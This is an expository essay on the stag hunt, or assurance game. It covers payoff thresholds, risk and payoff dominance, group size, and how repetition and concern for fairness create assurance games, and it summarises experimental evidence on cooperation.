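# Assurance games: why cooperation and competition each sustain themselves

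## The assurance game and its two stable outcomes

In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each person does best by doing what the others do, and everyone would rather that all cooperate than that all hold back. Such games are part of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A group can settle into either cooperating or holding back and stay there, even though every member would prefer that all cooperate.

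The name "stag hunt" comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). Rousseau imagined early people hunting a deer together. Each knew that success depended on his staying at his post, but if a hare ran within reach of one of them, he would chase it without scruple and care little that his companions lost the deer. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Skyrms (2001) pointed out that the story leaves much open, including what a hare is worth and how likely the hunt is to succeed if everybody stays put. He assumed that each hunter chooses between stag and hare, that his chance of catching a hare does not depend on anyone else, that he has no chance of taking a stag alone, and that a share of a stag is worth more to him than a hare.

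David Hume had already described a case with the same structure in *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Two men row a boat together without having promised each other anything. Each pulls his oar "upon the supposition, that something is to be perform'd on the other part". If both row, they get where they want to go. If either stops, the boat goes nowhere, and the man who rows alone is worst off because he has wasted his effort. The incentives are like those in Rousseau's story, although Hume's rowers keep cooperating and joint action breaks down in Rousseau's.

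### The payoffs

Two players each choose to cooperate (hunt stag, row) or defect (hunt hare, rest the oar). Four letters stand for a player's possible payoffs, and the numbers come from Skyrms's example.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| **Player defects** | T = 3 | P = 3 |

The letters come from the prisoner's dilemma, discussed below, and stand for reward, sucker, temptation and punishment. These names fit the hunt poorly, because a hunter has little temptation to chase a hare when his partner is waiting for the stag.

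Three conditions make the game an assurance game. R exceeds T, so a player does better by cooperating if the other cooperates. P exceeds S, so a player does better by defecting if the other defects. R exceeds P, so both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* also requires T to exceed S, and the hunting story meets that condition.

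In the example, T equals P because one hunter's success with hares doesn't depend on the other's choice. Skyrms allows for a variant in which two hare hunters get in each other's way, so a hare hunter does a little better when his partner hunts stag. T is then somewhat larger than P, but the game is still an assurance game as long as T stays below R.

A best reply is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what he expects the other to do. If a hunter is sure that his partner will hunt stag, his best reply is stag, which gives him 4 instead of 3. If he is sure that his partner will hunt hare, his best reply is hare, which gives him 3 instead of 0. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, in which each is a best reply to the others. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. A mismatched pair is not an equilibrium, because each hunter could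 have done better by switching. The one hunting stag gets 0 and could have had 3, while the one hunting hare gets 3 and could have had 4.

An outcome is an equilibrium in this sense if no one can gain by changing course while everyone else carries on as before. Two hare hunters would each gain 1 by switching together, but either would lose 3 by switching alone. Skyrms sees this as the general form of the problem that social contract theories address. Both the lawless condition before the contract and life under the contract have to be equilibria, because otherwise people would have no difficulty in leaving the first, and the second would not last.

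The difficulty also depends on each hunter choosing without knowing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that hardly any problem remains if one hunter moves first and the other sees what he does. The second hunter will match the first hunter's choice, and the first, foreseeing this, will hunt stag.

### How much confidence cooperation takes

Most of the time a hunter is sure of neither thing. Suppose he thinks that his partner will cooperate with probability p. By cooperating he can expect pR + (1 − p)S on average, and by defecting pT + (1 − p)P. Cooperating is a best reply when

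pR + (1 − p)S ≥ pT + (1 − p)P,

which rearranges to p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S). Solving for p gives the threshold belief, written p*:

p* = (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

With Skyrms's numbers, this is 3 / (1 + 3), or 3/4. A hunter should hunt stag if he thinks his partner is more than 75% likely to cooperate, and hare if he thinks the chance is lower.

The formula compares the losses from two possible mistakes. P − S is what a hunter loses by cooperating when his partner defects, here 3. R − T is what he loses by defecting when his partner cooperates, here 1. Hunting stag is therefore a bet that risks 3 to win 1, and it is worthwhile only if the partner is at least three times as likely to cooperate as to defect. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, the economists van Damme and Carlsson (1993) describe a riskier bet, in which a person wins $10,000 if a stranger accepts the same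 bet and loses $90,000 if the stranger declines. This raises the threshold to 0.9, and van Damme and Carlsson believe that many people would hesitate even after talking to the stranger.

The formula does not include R − P, the payoff gap between the two equilibria. Take R = 10, T = 9, P = 3 and S = 0. Mutual cooperation now beats mutual defection by 7 instead of 1, but the threshold is still 3/4 because a player who defects on a cooperator also does much better than before. A player who maximises his expected payoff should make the same choice in both games if he holds the same belief, though it would take experiments to show whether real people do.

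The game also has a mixed equilibrium at the threshold itself, where each hunter chooses at random and hunts stag with probability 3/4. Each then expects 3 from the stag (three quarters of 4) and 3 from the hare, so neither can gain by changing his odds. The average payoff is 3, no more than under mutual defection, because the hunters' choices fail to match in six cases out of sixteen.

This equilibrium is unstable. If the hunter's belief rises from 0.75 to 0.76, his expected payoff from stag is 3.04, against 3 from hare, so he hunts stag for certain. If it falls to 0.74, his expected payoff from stag is 2.96, so he hunts hare for certain. The equilibrium is also unstable in a large population whose members meet in random pairs and gradually switch to whichever choice has had the higher payoff. If 76% hunt stag, stag has the higher payoff, and each hare hunter who switches increases its advantage,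 until everybody hunts stag. If 74% hunt stag, the same process leads everybody to hunt hare. The two matched outcomes are stable. A few hare hunters in a population of stag hunters do worse than their neighbours and have reason to switch back, as do a few stag hunters among hare hunters.

It makes more sense to read p* as a boundary than as a forecast of how often people will cooperate. If hares become more valuable, so that T and P rise from 3 to 3.6, the threshold rises to 0.9, because a hunter needs more confidence to give up a better safe option. If p* were a forecast, the same change would mean that people hunt stag more often because hares have become more attractive, which is hard to believe.

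The boundary, p* = 0.75, divides the possible beliefs into two ranges. The basin of attraction of cooperation is the range for which cooperating is a best reply, from 0.75 to 1, and its size is 1 − p*, or 1/4. The basin of attraction of defection is the remaining 3/4. *Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) uses this second fraction to measure how confident a player can be that the partner will cooperate before hunting hare, the safe choice, stops being a best reply. The size of cooperation's basin would equal the chance of cooperation only if players' beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the payoffs give no reason to assume that they are.

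### Two ways for an equilibrium to be better

Game theorists compare the two equilibria by two standards, which Silva takes from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. In an assurance game, this is always mutual cooperation, because R exceeds P.

In a symmetric game with two choices, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one in which both players make the choice that is the best reply to a partner equally likely to do either thing. In Skyrms's example, a hunter facing such a partner expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, so mutual defection is risk-dominant. In general, mutual defection is risk-dominant when T + P exceeds R + S, and here the sums are 6 and 4. This is equivalent to p* being above one half, or to P − S being larger than R − T.

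Payoff dominance and risk dominance need not conflict. If the value of a shared stag rises from 4 to 7, the threshold drops to 3/7, or about 0.43. Mutual cooperation is then both the more rewarding equilibrium and the one a wholly undecided hunter would aim for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the term "stag hunt dilemma" for games in which the two standards conflict, as they do with Skyrms's original numbers.

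The usual argument for assuming that a partner is equally likely to choose stag or hare is the principle of indifference, which holds that someone with no information about which of two things will happen should give them equal weight. The principle is debatable, and it doesn't apply to a hunter who knows anything about his partner. Under maximin, a more cautious rule, a player chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. In every assurance game that fits the Stanford definition, that option is the hare, however large the stag, because S is the lowest payoff in the table. The encyclopedia's objection seems right: maximin suits games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, because a rational opponent is then trying to bring about the worst case. A fellow hunter has no such motive and may be happy to see his partner do well.

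Skyrms concludes from the example that a pessimist will hunt hare, and so will a player who thinks his partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare. Rational players can still hunt stag together, but they need a measure of trust to do it.

### Neighbouring games

Small changes in the order of the payoffs produce games with quite different problems.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Equilibria without randomising |
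|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | R > T, P > S, R > P | Cooperate | Defect | Both cooperate; both defect (worse for both) |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Defect | Defect | Both defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Defect | Cooperate | One cooperates, the other defects |
| Pure coordination | R = P > S = T | Match | Match | Either match, equally good |

In a pure coordination game, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, drivers need to match, but neither side is better or safer than the other, and the labels "cooperate" and "defect" have no meaning. In chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and swerving counts as cooperating. Each driver wants to stay on course if the other swerves and to swerve if the other does not.

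The prisoner's dilemma is the game most easily confused with the assurance game. Skyrms gives it the payoffs R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2. Defecting brings a player 1 more whatever his partner does, so his choice doesn't depend on what he expects the partner to do, and two players who both follow their interest get 2 each when they could have had 3. Lowering only T, from 4 to 2.5, turns the game into an assurance game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a complaint by Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore that a "problem of cooperation" with the structure of a true prisoner's dilemma would have no solution, because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in that game. On this view, the assurance game is often the better model of situations where cooperation is hard to get but possible.

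From outside, a single act of defection looks the same in an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma. The games differ in what a player would do if he were certain that his partner would cooperate. He would cooperate too in an assurance game, but would still defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Repeated play can change that by turning a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

The economist Amartya Sen (1967) drew this distinction for games with many players in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, and the name "assurance" comes from him. As Hammond (2008) recounts in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, Sen introduced two games to discuss what a society's discount rate should be and which policies might bring about the right amount of saving. The discount rate is the rate at which a society marks down future benefits against present ones when it decides how much to consume and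 how much to save. In the "isolation paradox", a prisoner's dilemma with many players, defecting pays each person more whatever the rest do, though all would be better off if all cooperated. In the "assurance problem", cooperating is the best reply only when everybody else cooperates.

The difference matters for policy. People in an isolation paradox defect even when certain that everyone else will cooperate, so getting them to cooperate requires changing their payoffs, for example with a tax or a penalty. People in an assurance problem already want to cooperate if the others do, but they lack confidence that the others will.

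### More than two players

In another part of the *Treatise*, Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each can easily know the other's mind and each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. He thought it difficult, and indeed impossible, for a thousand people to agree on such a project. Skyrms reads the passage as comparing a small stag hunt with a large one, in which the problem of trust multiplies.

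The multiplication is easy to work out if success requires everyone. Let there be n players, keep the payoffs of the example, and suppose that each player cooperates independently with probability q. A given player then has n − 1 others to worry about, and the chance that all of them cooperate is q multiplied by itself n − 1 times. Cooperating is a best reply when

q^(n−1) ≥ p*.

With p* = 3/4, the confidence that a player needs in each of the others rises quickly.

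| Players | Required probability that each of the others cooperates |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.997 |
| 1,000 | 0.9997 |

For cooperation to be worthwhile in Hume's meadow with a thousand owners, each must believe that any particular neighbour has no more than about a three in ten thousand chance of failing him. If each hunter is 75% likely to turn up, which is just enough for a party of two, the chance that the other nine in a party of ten all turn up is only 7.5%. A hunter who goes out for the stag can then expect 0.3, when a hare would have brought him 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests real all-or-nothing cases, such as a lake that a single polluter would spoil or an investigation that a single leak would thwart.

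This calculation depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that players choose independently. If all the others listen to the same leader or have heard the same rumour, they may well act as a block. In the extreme case where they all cooperate or all defect, a player needs only 75% confidence that they will cooperate, however many of them there are. Cooperation therefore has a better chance in large groups than the table suggests when something links their members' choices, but a rumour of defection is also more dangerous to them.

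The other assumption is that the hunt needs everybody. Van Damme and Carlsson study a more general game, in which the safe choice always pays the same and the payoff from cooperating rises with the share of players who cooperate. Suppose that k hunters out of ten get 4 × k/10 each, so that five get 2 each, eight get 3.2 and all ten still get 4. A player's own participation now raises the payoff, and a few absences only partly reduce it. To join the hunt, he needs to believe that each of the others will cooperate with probability 0.72 in a group of ten, and just under 0.75 in a group of a thousand. The extreme requirements in the table therefore come from needing unanimity rather than from group size alone.

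The more general game still has only two stable outcomes, provided that a person cooperating alone gets less than the safe payoff. Van Damme and Carlsson prove this by supposing that some players cooperate and others do not. If cooperating currently yields less than the safe choice, any cooperator gains by switching to the safe choice. If it yields more, any defector gains by cooperating, since another cooperator never lowers the payoff from cooperating. Someone therefore always has a reason to switch until everyone cooperates or nobody does.

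### What "competition" can mean

When the members of a group stop cooperating, people use the word "competition" for several kinds of conduct that have different motives.

Skyrms's hare hunter is taking the safe option, not working against anybody. His payoff is the same whatever his partner does, because T equals P. He hunts hare because he doubts that his partner will wait for the stag, and he would hunt stag if that doubt were removed.

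Another example is withholding a contribution. Van Damme and Carlsson interpret the safe choice in their game as shirking in a team whose members waste their effort unless enough of them work, or as refusing to pay towards a shared facility. The second case is an assurance game only if the facility needs enough people to pay before it is built, contributors get no refund if it isn't built, and non-payers can't use it. Under those conditions, a person keeps his money because he expects the project to fail. If non-payers could use the facility, a person might keep his money because he expected the project to succeed. That is free riding, which belongs to the prisoner's dilemma and its relatives, although a record of who paid would look the same in both cases.

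A hunter who wants to beat his partner can do so by abandoning the partner, who is still waiting for the stag. The deserter then gets 3 and the partner gets 0, but the deserter would have had 4 by staying. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, described a "foul-dealer" who gains by deserting a cooperative group and leaves the others worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Desertion in an assurance game can harm the others in this way, but because R exceeds T, the deserter also loses.

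The basic assurance game describes the hunter who plays safe and the team member who holds back effort for fear of wasting it, but not a player who wants to come out ahead of his partner. If that player cared only about the difference between their payoffs, he would value making the same choice as his partner at 0, defecting while his partner cooperates at 3, and cooperating while his partner defects at −3. Defecting would then be his best reply to either choice, so assurance that his partner will cooperate would not change what he does.

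## How repetition and concern for others turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game

People whose material payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma may still be playing an assurance game. If they expect to meet again, defecting now can lower their payoffs later, and if they care how the other person fares, their own material payoff is only part of what they want. The prisoner's dilemma that Skyrms uses can illustrate both effects.

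| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 3 | S = 1 |
| **Player defects** | T = 4 | P = 2 |

Played once by people who care only about their own payoffs, this game has mutual defection as its only equilibrium.

### Repetition

In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes described a character called the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement when doing so benefits him. Hobbes replied that no society would knowingly accept a man who reasons this way. Hume similarly argued that a person can do another a service "without bearing him any real kindness", because he foresees that the other will return it. Skyrms turns these arguments into a calculation.

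Suppose that after every round there is a 0.6 chance of another. The first round is certain, the second has a probability of 0.6, the third 0.36 and so on. These probabilities add up to 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 expected rounds, or 1.5 after the first. Skyrms compares two strategies, meaning plans for the whole game. A player using "always defect" defects in every round, while one using "Trigger" cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for ever.

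Two Trigger players cooperate throughout, so each expects 3 × 2.5 = 7.5. If a Trigger player meets someone who always defects, he gets 1 in the first round and 2 in each later one, so he expects 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4. The defector gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later one, so he expects 4 + 2 × 1.5 = 7. Two players who always defect expect 2 × 2.5 = 5 each.

| | Partner plays Trigger | Partner always defects |
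|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Trigger** | 7.5 | 4 |
| **Player always defects** | 7 | 5 |

This is an assurance game. Trigger is the best reply to Trigger, by 0.5, and always defecting is the best reply to always defecting, by 1. The threshold belief is

p* = (5 − 4) / [(7.5 − 7) + (5 − 4)] = 2/3.

A player should therefore start by cooperating only if he thinks his partner is at least two-thirds likely to be playing Trigger. Skyrms thinks repetition has changed the problem of cooperation into a stag hunt, not solved it. The Foole's policy is still a best reply among people who expect one another to be Fooles.

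The same steps work for any chance of another round, written δ. A player who defects on a Trigger partner gains T − R at once and loses R − P in every later round, of which he can expect δ/(1 − δ). A player who tries Trigger on someone who always defects loses P − S, and only in the first round. The threshold belief is then

p* = (P − S) / [δ/(1 − δ) × (R − P) − (T − R) + (P − S)].

In the example all three differences equal 1, and the formula shrinks to p* = (1 − δ)/δ.

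| Chance of another round | Expected rounds | p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 3/4 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.11 |

When the chance of another round is below 1/2, the repeated game is still a prisoner's dilemma. At 1/2, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but a player must be certain that his partner will cooperate. Between 1/2 and 2/3, the game is an assurance game in which mutual defection is risk-dominant. Mutual cooperation is risk-dominant only above 2/3. The gap R − P has no effect on the threshold in a single stag hunt, but it matters here because a defector loses it in every later round.

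Trigger and always defect are only two of infinitely many strategies. Including tit for tat makes no difference, because a player who cooperates first and then copies his partner's last choice earns exactly what a Trigger player would against either strategy in the table. Other strategies do change the comparison. At a continuation chance of 0.6, a player whose partner always cooperates expects 10 from always defecting and 7.5 from Trigger. Against a suspicious partner, who defects first and copies afterwards, he expects 5 from always defecting and 5.2 from Trigger. The threshold is a good guide only if such partners are rare or their effects happen to cancel out.

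Some evidence suggests that the simplification is tolerable. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, collected estimates of the strategies people used in 17 experimental conditions. Always defect, Trigger and tit for tat together made up more than half of the strategies in 15 of those conditions. Unconditional cooperation was usually rare, although it reached 24% in one condition.

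### Repeated dilemmas in the laboratory

Experimenters create such games by telling participants the chance of another round and using a random draw to decide when each game ends. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played prisoner's dilemmas, some of them single-round, under 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation chances. Participants played several games in a row, usually with a new partner each time.

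That experience mattered a great deal. In the earliest experiments, each person played only one repeated game per condition, and a longer expected future raised cooperation only a little. Dal Bó and Fréchette used the pooled data to estimate the effect of raising the chance of another round from about 0.1 to 0.9 in a slightly milder dilemma than Skyrms's. First-round cooperation rose from 49% to 62% in people's first game, but from 20% to 81% in their fifteenth.

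By the seventh game, 49% of participants cooperated in the first round when mutual cooperation was an equilibrium, compared with 14% when it was not. When cooperation was risk-dominant, 56% cooperated, compared with 16% when it was not. When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in single-round dilemmas. An assurance structure alone therefore did little to increase cooperation in these experiments.

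Participants did not always cooperate, even when cooperation was risk-dominant. Two of the conditions had the same continuation chance, 0.875, and cooperation was risk-dominant in both. In the first round of their seventh game, 86% of participants cooperated when the payoffs put p* at about 0.05, but only about a third did when the payoffs put it at 0.35. Among players in their fifteenth game, cooperation rose as p* fell below one half, while differences in p* above one half had no clear effect. Dal Bó and Fréchette caution that a rival measure, the distance between the actual continuation chance and the chance at which cooperation becomes risk-dominant, fits about as well. The two measures are so closely correlated in the existing experiments that their effects cannot be separated.

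Participants also seem to have revised their beliefs about other people as they played. Those whose last partner had opened by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to open the next game by cooperating, even though they usually had a different partner. We would expect this if some people were failing to cooperate because they doubted that others would.

### Larger groups

Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues tested the threshold in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* by changing the number of players. In one condition, where the threshold is 1/3, pairs played for $29, $20, $11 and $2 (Skyrms's payoffs on a different scale), with a 3/4 chance of another round. In the last five of twenty games, 50% of participants cooperated in the first round, almost exactly the rate the experimenters had expected from the pooled data.

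In groups of four, a player received the payoffs for facing a cooperator only if all three others cooperated. To justify cooperating, a player who thinks the others choose independently needs a confidence of 0.69 (the cube root of 1/3) that each will cooperate, by the same reasoning as for a large hunting party. If he expects them to act as a block, 1/3 is still enough. First-round cooperation fell from 50% to 3.5%, which is hard to reconcile with players seeing the others as a block. Boczoń and colleagues estimated that players assumed almost no correlation between the others' choices.

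They then cut both the gain from defecting on cooperators and the loss from cooperating alone from $9 to $1. In groups of four, this brings the threshold back to 1/3, the same as for the original pairs. In the first round, 79% cooperated in the groups of four, against 50% in the pairs. After the first round, cooperation was similar, at 41% in these groups and 45% in the pairs. The threshold was therefore a better predictor of whether cooperation would last than of whether people would try it.

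Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, studied groups of two to nine people in games that ran continuously for a minute on average. They set the payoffs so that mutual cooperation became an equilibrium at the same minimum continuation probability for every group size. Average cooperation still fell from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine.

A player's payoff in these games rose gradually with the share of cooperators. In a stag hunt played once with such payoffs, players in a large group need hardly more confidence that the others will cooperate than players in a small one. Repeating the game makes unanimity necessary again, because Trigger players stop cooperating as soon as anyone defects. Groups of four or more seldom or never reached full cooperation.

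The threshold correctly predicts that cooperation falls with group size, but it poorly predicts how much people cooperated. Even if people need two seconds to react to a defection, p* for a pair with Skyrms's payoffs is only about 3% in a game expected to last a minute. Almost any trust should have been enough for a pair to cooperate, yet pairs cooperated little more than half the time. Inexperience explains some of the shortfall, since cooperation in pairs was 29 percentage points higher in the last seven games than in the first seven.

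A further experiment by Boczoń and colleagues comes closest to testing whether repetition creates an assurance game. If it does, players who no longer doubt each other should cooperate, but only if another round is likely enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium that survives a little doubt. Groups of four could exchange messages before each game, which used payoffs with which such groups had almost never cooperated. With a 3/4 chance of another round, 99% of participants cooperated in the first round and 81% of choices in later rounds were cooperative. With a 1/2 chance, where a player must be certain that everyone else will cooperate, the figures were 30% and 4%.

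### Concern for others

Repetition cannot explain cooperation between strangers who will never meet again. For them, an assurance game can arise from what they want. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assume that some people dislike unequal outcomes. In a game for two, such a person values an outcome at

own payoff − α × (the partner's lead) − β × (the player's own lead),

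where each lead counts as zero for whoever is not ahead. The number α measures distress at being behind, and β measures guilt at being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β lies between 0 and 1 and is no larger than α, so that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. A person with β = 0.5 doesn't mind whether he keeps a dollar or gives it to a partner who has less.

In Skyrms's dilemma, the two players' payoffs differ by 3 whenever their choices differ. The values become:

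| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 1 − 3α |
| **Player defects** | 4 − 3β | 2 |

Cooperating is a best reply to a cooperator when 3 ≥ 4 − 3β, that is, when β is at least 1/3. For any prisoner's dilemma, the condition is

β ≥ (T − R) / (T − S).

The numerator is the money a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, and the denominator is the inequality he creates by doing so. If both players meet the condition, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If only one does, the other will defect against him, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Mutual defection is an equilibrium in every case, because a player who cooperates alone gets less money and falls behind the other player.

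The threshold belief in the example is

p* = (1 + 3α) / (3α + 3β).

With α and β both at 0.6, p* is 0.78. Raising α to 2 increases it to 0.90, so a stronger dislike of being behind makes a person with enough guilt to cooperate more reluctant to take the risk. Because α is never smaller than β and β is below 1, p* is always above 2/3. More generally, under Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions, dislike of inequality can turn any prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but mutual defection remains risk-dominant. Unlike this kind of concern, repetition can make cooperation risk-dominant if the players expect to keep playing for long enough.

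Someone who would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one, but would rather defect than be exploited, has what may be called assurance preferences, after Sen's assurance problem. Guilt about being ahead is one possible reason for ranking the outcomes this way, but the term applies whatever the reason.

Another motive is reciprocity. In a model by the economist Matthew Rabin, which Fehr and Schmidt summarise, people want to be nice to those who treat them fairly and to punish those who hurt them, and they judge an action by the intention behind it. A partner who cooperates in Skyrms's dilemma gives up 1 to raise the other player's payoff by 2, which looks kind. If returning the kindness is worth more to the other player than the 1 gained by defecting, that player cooperates too. A partner who defects gives the other player no kindness to return, so mutual cooperation and mutual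 defection can both be equilibria. Fehr and Fischbacher stress in *Why Social Preferences Matter* that reciprocity in this sense differs from Hume's exchange of favours, because a reciprocal person responds to kindness even when he expects nothing further from it.

In this example, concern for others produces an assurance game only if it depends on what the other person does. Suppose a person is an unconditional altruist who values each unit his partner receives at w units of his own. Cooperating lowers his own payoff by 1 and raises his partner's by 2, whether the partner cooperates or defects. Once w exceeds 1/2, he therefore cooperates in both cases and needs no assurance that his partner will do the same.

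Evidence of such conditional concern comes from prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. A selfish second mover would always defect. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt cite, second movers very often answered cooperation with cooperation, and first movers cooperated much more than players who chose simultaneously.

### Equilibria from measured preferences

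These models assume a motive. Wolff, in *What are the equilibria in linear public-good experiments?*, instead measured how people respond to one another and worked out the equilibria from those responses. He used public goods games, in which contributions to a common pot benefit everyone but cost the contributor more than they return to him. With two players who each give everything or nothing, such a game is a prisoner's dilemma.

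Each participant stated how much he would contribute for every possible contribution by the others, knowing that his answer could decide real payments. Wolff treated these answers as best replies. He then searched every group the participants could have formed for equilibria, meaning sets of contributions in which each person's contribution was his stated response to the others'. If two people each match the other exactly, any equal pair of contributions is an equilibrium, from nothing to everything. If one matches and the other contributes half as much as his partner, the only equilibrium is for both to contribute nothing, even though both are willing to reciprocate.

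Wolff compared the results with a version of Fehr and Schmidt's model that specifies how common each degree of guilt is.

| Group and return to the contributor per unit given | Groups with several equilibria, from measured responses | Predicted by Fehr and Schmidt's model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, 0.67 | 31% | 16% |
| Pairs, 0.75 | 57% | 49% |
| Groups of three, 0.5 | 38% | 6% |

The pairs with a return of 0.67 faced the same incentives as the players in Skyrms's dilemma. The model is least accurate for groups of three, where it implies that one selfish member is enough to stop everyone from contributing. But real participants were often willing to give something when only one of the other two did.

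A group can have several equilibria without being in an assurance game, since even the best of them may involve only small contributions. A stricter count includes only groups that had both an equilibrium with no contributions and one in which members gave at least 80% of their money. These made up 17% of the pairs with Skyrms's incentives, 38% of the other pairs and 21% of the groups of three. In 60% of the groups of three, giving nothing was the only equilibrium. Concern for others therefore creates assurance games fairly often, but by this count most groups in Wolff's data were not in one.

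Wolff calculated these equilibria with full knowledge of everyone's responses. Strangers lack that knowledge, which is a serious obstacle to cooperation in Skyrms's dilemma. Suppose some people feel enough guilt to cooperate with a cooperator and the rest always defect. Even if everyone in the first group cooperates, a player's chance of meeting a cooperator is no higher than that group's share of the population. Since p* is above 2/3 under Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions, the group would have to include more than two thirds of people for cooperating with a stranger to be a best reply. The model's prediction of 16% for pairs implies a share of only 40%, because 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

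In *Predicting Voluntary Contributions by ‘Revealed-Preference Nash-Equilibrium’*, Wolff tested whether the calculated equilibria nevertheless predict what people do in games played once. Across eight data sets, the equilibria predicted the distribution of contributions better than either Fehr and Schmidt's model or the assumption that everyone maximises their own money. In seven of the eight, players knew nothing about their partners' preferences.

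In the eighth, Wolff showed each of 152 participants how their partner had responded in an earlier part of the session. Where the method gave a prediction, it matched the participant's exact contribution, out of six possible amounts, 51% of the time, compared with 41% for pure self-interest. Accuracy was 65% among participants whose own responses were stable and who believed other people's were too, and 36% among those who met neither condition. The gap suggests that people's confidence in their knowledge of a partner's motives matters, as well as the motives themselves.

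Participants who knew their partner's responses still could not tell from them which equilibrium to aim for. Of the 50 participants in pairs with more than one equilibrium, 36% chose the contribution that matched the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, 26% chose one that matched the lowest or an average equilibrium, and 36% chose an amount that matched no equilibrium.

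## The view that players who reason or talk together reach the better outcome

Even the participants in Wolff's experiment who knew how their partners would respond often missed the best equilibrium. Yet several leading game theorists have thought that the choice should be easy. Both players prefer the payoff-dominant equilibrium and know that they both do, so on this view sensible people should aim for it, especially if they can talk first.

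### Focal points and payoff dominance

The economist Thomas Schelling found that people can often match each other's choices without communicating. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) describes one of his examples, in which two people each name a positive whole number and win a prize only if they name the same one. Matching on any number is an equilibrium, but most people pick 1, which stands out as the smallest. A focal point is an equilibrium that stands out in this way, so that each player expects the other to aim for it.

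Mutual cooperation is a natural focal point in an assurance game because both players like it best. Schelling considered two countries choosing between war and peace. Each gets 4 if both keep the peace and 2 if both go to war, while a country that attacks a peaceful neighbour gets 3 and its victim gets 0. Keeping the peace is the better choice only if the other country is more than 2/3 likely to do the same, so war is risk-dominant. Schelling still thought peace the most plausible outcome, provided that both sides are rational, carry out their plans without mistakes and know each other's payoffs. He added that a little nervousness about the other side's intentions could be enough to destroy it.

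But focal points do not always favour the better equilibrium. Schelling held that nobody can deduce from the payoffs alone what people will find salient, just as nobody can prove that a joke is bound to be funny. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine two colleagues who want to eat together in a town with three good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. If they forget to name a place, they may both think of the station, though eating together there is worth 1 to each of them and eating together at any of the others is worth 3. In a stag hunt, either choice may stand out, the hare because it is safe or the stag because it is worth more.

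John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) sets out a procedure for choosing one equilibrium in any game. In an assurance game with two players and two choices, the procedure gives payoff dominance, the preference for the better equilibrium, absolute priority over risk dominance. Harsanyi and Selten gave it priority because they did not expect players to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium unless "payoff dominance is part of the rationality concept they are using", and they warned that free communication might not help by itself (quoted in Clark, Kay and Sefton, *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, 1997). They therefore assumed that rational players prefer this equilibrium, rather than deriving the preference from something more basic. Harsanyi later dropped the assumption and relied on risk dominance alone.

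### "What should we do?"

The main objection is that a hunter can't work out what to do from a common interest alone. He should go for the stag if he expects his partner to. His partner should do so if he expects the first hunter to, and the first hunter can expect that only if he thinks his partner expects it of him. This chain of expectations goes on forever without giving either hunter a reason to expect the stag in the first place, and it works equally well for the hare. Ellingsen and Östling state in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* that every outcome of a stag hunt is rationalizable, meaning that each choice is a best reply to something a player could believe about a rational partner, who could have equally good grounds for his own beliefs.

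The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach answered that the hunter's difficulty comes from the question he asks. He cannot work out "What should I do?" without predicting his partner's choice. A person who reasons as a member of a team asks "What should we do?" instead. He finds the pair of choices that is best for the two of them together and does his part in it. In a stag hunt, that means both hunt stag.

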